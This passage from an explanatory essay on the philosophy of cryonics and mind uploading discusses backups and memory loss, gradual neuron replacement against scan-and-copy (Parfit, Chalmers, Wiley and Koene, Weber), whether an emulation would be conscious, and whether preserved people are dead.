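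To the restored woman, this is a mild case of amnesia. She is missing four days of memories, about 0.03% of a 40-year life and no more than some people lose to a concussion. The woman about to crash on Friday is in a different position, because nothing she has thought or felt since Monday will affect the person who wakes up.

Both women are continuous with the woman who went to bed on Monday, but not necessarily with each other. Parfit (1993) explains that psychological continuity carries over from one stage to the next only when traced in a single direction in time, just as two sisters descend from the same mother but not from each other. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues instead that the relation Parfit cares about does hold across branches. That would seem to help the woman on Friday, but the paper treats it as a problem for Parfit, because his relation may then not be what people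 ordinarily mean by survival.

Parfit compares this to taking sleeping pills that cause amnesia. He had taken pills that left him awake for an hour, and by morning he had forgotten the second half of it. During that half-hour he was on a short branch of his own, because the man who woke up would remember none of his thoughts from it. People don't regard taking such a pill as suicide, so perhaps the woman on Friday shouldn't regard the crash as death.

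This is a good reply to someone who cares only about memory and character. But the man who takes the pill also wakes up with the same brain in the same body, which may be why he isn't afraid. So the pill case fits the same-brain view at least as well as it fits Parfit's.

The philosopher David Lewis developed a theory, which Olson discusses, that makes the woman's position clearer. On this theory, there were two people all along, who shared a single life until Monday night, like two railway lines that share a track before they diverge. One dies on Friday and the other wakes up in the computer. On Monday, neither could have known which she was, but by Friday the woman in the car knows that she is the one who dies.

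Whether the backup should comfort her depends on what she is worried about. Parfit distinguishes direct concern, such as the dread of pain and death, from derivative concern, which comes from caring about other things. If she is worried about her children or an unfinished book, the backup should comfort her on any theory of personal identity, provided the copy is good enough. Someone who loves the children as she does will look after them and finish the book much as she would have.

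It is harder to find a reason for her to expect that she herself will wake up. The same-brain view and animalism give her none. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, Kenneth Hayworth has argued that identity consists mainly in memories, so creating and deleting branches might be acceptable as long as the memories persist. On that view, she loses only four days of memories. On Parfit's view, her prospects are about as good as ordinary survival, though he admits he would find this hard to believe in such a situation.

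Saving copies more often, as Moravec proposed, would leave very little to forget. But even if the last copy were one second old, the woman would still have lived for a second on a branch that ended. A recorder that ran until the moment of death would avoid this, leaving only the usual dispute about whether an emulation is the same person.

Old backups would also create problems for the law. In Parfit's 1987 paper, a judge convicts Parfit's replica, called Backup, of a crime that Parfit committed before the copying. Backup protests that he didn't exist at the time. Most people would side with him, but if identity consists only of psychological connections, it is hard to say why he is less guilty than Parfit. Parfit suggests that perhaps nobody ever deserves punishment. If the woman had stolen something on Wednesday, the case against her restored self would be weaker still, because she would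 not remember intending to do it.

### Does it help to go slowly?

Many people who would refuse a destructive scan feel better about gradual replacement, and Chalmers gives an argument that supports them. Suppose doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. Any one month's replacement seems unlikely to kill him. If he survives each one, he is still alive after 100 months, with an entirely artificial brain.

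The same argument seems to work if the process takes a day, an hour or a minute. In the extreme case, the doctors replace every neuron at once. If Dave survives the slow version, it seems he should also survive this one. Chalmers finds the argument suggestive but not decisive. He thinks a pessimist's best answer is that a person's continued identity depends on the intermediate stages, in which old and new parts work together.

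Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, extend the argument to scanning. They assume that both procedures end with exactly the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. Their reasoning has two steps:

1. Scanning a brain and building the artificial one elsewhere differs from instant replacement only in distance. Even in replacement, each neuron hands over its job to a device 10 to 100 micrometres away. Across 86 billion neurons, these jumps add up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres. If they are harmless, a few metres across an operating room should be too.
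2. Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. "Gradual" is also a relative term, because finishing in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second. Finishing in one day would take a million a second.

It would be arbitrary to say that a person survives below some exact speed or distance and dies above it. Wiley and Koene conclude that gradual replacement and scanning must either both preserve a person or both fail, and they believe that both succeed.

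The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic about both. In a 2012 paper that Wiley and Koene quote, they object that a person would have to jump from the brain to the computer without passing through the space between them, which things don't normally do. They think gradual replacement raises the same difficulties. Wiley and Koene reply that minds have no location and so don't need to move. Their reply won't persuade someone who thinks a person is a material thing, because it assumes the opposite.

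Weber defends the middle position, that people could survive gradual replacement but not scanning. He points out that speed matters for ordinary objects. A tree that replaces its cells over the years is the same tree, but destroying all its cells and replacing them at once would produce a new tree. He argues that this is because an object that lasts has to cause its own later states, and new parts can help do this only after they have become working parts of the object.

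His simplified model has 100 parts, and each new part takes three units of time to become integrated. If one part is replaced per unit of time, 97% of the working parts are integrated at any moment. The share falls to 85% at five parts per unit, 70% at ten, and zero if all the parts are replaced instantly.

To apply the model to a brain, we can assume, purely for illustration, that an artificial neuron takes an hour to become integrated. Only about 0.04% of the neurons would then be unintegrated at any moment in a 100-day procedure, and about 4% in a one-day procedure. If the whole procedure took less than an hour, the last original neuron would be gone before any artificial one was integrated. Under this model, a day might be slow enough and a minute too fast, but nobody knows how long integration would take or what share of unintegrated neurons would be too high.

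Weber accepts that his view leaves some borderline cases, as there are for trees and ships. He also notes that a series of differences that each seem irrelevant can add up to one that matters, which weakens Wiley and Koene's reasoning. Wiley and Koene are right that the finished brain would give no clue to how it was made, but people still care whether a painting is the original, even though a forgery might be indistinguishable from it.

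Gradual replacement is therefore the safer choice for someone unsure which theory is right, and Chalmers prefers it for that reason. It would require a living brain and devices that don't exist, so it can't directly help someone in storage. Chalmers suggests that future doctors could revive a preserved brain and then replace it gradually.

### Would an emulation be conscious?

An emulation could talk and behave like the original person and still feel nothing, which would be no comfort to someone who hoped to see and feel things again. Whether an emulation is conscious is a separate question from whether it is the same person. As Chalmers points out, a perfect twin would have the same kinds of experiences as he does but would not be him.

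Philosophers with a biological theory of consciousness think only living tissue can have experiences. They might argue that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, so there is no reason to think a simulated brain would be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. They can reply that a simulated computer really computes, and that consciousness may be more like computing than like wetness.

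Chalmers argues for the functionalist side by imagining gradual replacement again. Each artificial neuron responds to signals exactly as the original did, so the person behaves as before and keeps saying that they see colours and feel pain. There are three possibilities:

- Their consciousness disappears suddenly. Then replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, could turn a fully conscious person into one who feels nothing.
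- It fades. At some point the person might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that they see in full colour.
- It stays the same.

Chalmers thinks the last is by far the most plausible. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) describes the argument as a common challenge to theories that say the mind is not physical. The argument also challenges biological theorists, who have to say when the experiences disappear and why the person doesn't notice.

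Doubters can reply that the artificial neurons copy whatever produces speech, so the person would go on describing colours whether or not they saw any. It seems bizarre that consciousness could fade without the person noticing, but nobody could rule it out, because no device detects consciousness. Chalmers predicts that people would stop doubting once their friends had gone through partial replacement and seemed normal. He is probably right, but that would show only that the doubt is hard to keep up.

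The argument also applies only to a perfect functional copy. The fly models described earlier treat all neurons as alike and leave out hormones and learning, and an early human emulation might have similar gaps. Even a functionalist could doubt that such a model would be conscious in the way the original person was.

A brain may also need a body. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that consciousness may depend on bodily regulation, action and surroundings, but argues that an emulation can include a virtual body and environment. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether any working body would be enough or it would have to match the original. If memories and character are in the brain, a generic body might be enough, provided the emulated brain could adapt to it. Reviving the preserved brain avoids most of these problems,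 because the same brain would have the person's experiences before preservation and after revival.

### Is a person in storage dead?

The law treats people in storage as dead, but under Merkle's information-theoretic definition, some of them would not be dead yet. The theories of identity help explain why people who know the same facts about a preserved brain can still disagree.

A brain vitrified without fixation still exists and is made of the same matter. If doctors restarted it, Chalmers thinks it would be natural to compare the person to someone waking from a long coma. Surgeons sometimes stop a patient's circulation during an operation, which causes a much shorter pause in brain activity, and nobody doubts that the patient is the same person afterwards. Such a gap therefore doesn't seem to end a person's existence.

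The amount of repair matters more. Parfit describes a gold watch that spends a month in pieces on a repairer's shelf. Whether or not the watch existed during that month, the owner gets the same watch back. Weber considers a Michelangelo statue that crumbles to dust over the centuries. He says that even putting all the original matter back in the same arrangement would produce a replica.

Merkle's repair machines would take a brain apart molecule by molecule and rebuild it, and it is hard to say whether this is more like the case of the watch or the statue. On some views, using the original molecules would help make the restored person the same person. On Weber's view, it might not be enough, because the machines, working from a record of the old brain, would be responsible for how the rebuilt one is arranged. Mending a few cracks in a vitrified brain does not raise this doubt.

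A chemically fixed brain would need almost total rebuilding before it could work again, so its owner would probably return as an emulation, if at all. Anyone who thinks survival requires the same working brain should therefore regard a fixed person as dead, or very nearly so, but those who accept Parfit's view can regard that person as waiting to be restored.

Death is better defined as the loss of whatever a person's survival requires than by whether anyone will actually revive them. If it depended on revival, whether a stored person is dead today would depend on whether a company keeps up its nitrogen deliveries in 2090. If survival requires the information in the brain, the nine people at Chatsworth died when they thawed, unless freezing had already destroyed that information, in which case they were dead the whole time they were stored.

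Nobody can yet tell whether the people in storage can recover. Calling them patients or corpses suggests an answer. "Preserved" is more accurate because it describes only what someone has done to them.

This uncertainty matters morally because people in storage have a great deal to lose if revival is possible. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the roughly 600 people in storage by 2024 had a 1% chance of revival. Letting them all thaw would then mean losing six lives on average. Even a small chance is a good reason not to treat them as ordinary remains, and the organisations that took their money have a stronger duty to protect them than anyone else does. But people in storage have no experiences, so they can't suffer from waiting, and a living patient who needs treatment has a far stronger claim on a doctor's time.

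Making stored people legally alive could backfire. Life insurance funds much of cryonics but pays out only on death, and a team that pumped fixative into a living patient could face a murder charge. A legislature could instead keep the declaration of death and give stored people special protection, such as making it illegal to abandon them or to scan them against their wishes.

Those wishes matter because a destructive scan can't be undone. For someone who believes that only their own brain could bring them back, it would destroy their last chance. Someone who thinks an emulation would be them may instead fear that whoever controls the computer would control them. Chalmers advises people who choose preservation to think about such questions when they write their instructions. Someone who can't decide between the theories could ask to wait for tissue repair and allow a scan only if repair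 proves impossible or the storage is about to fail.
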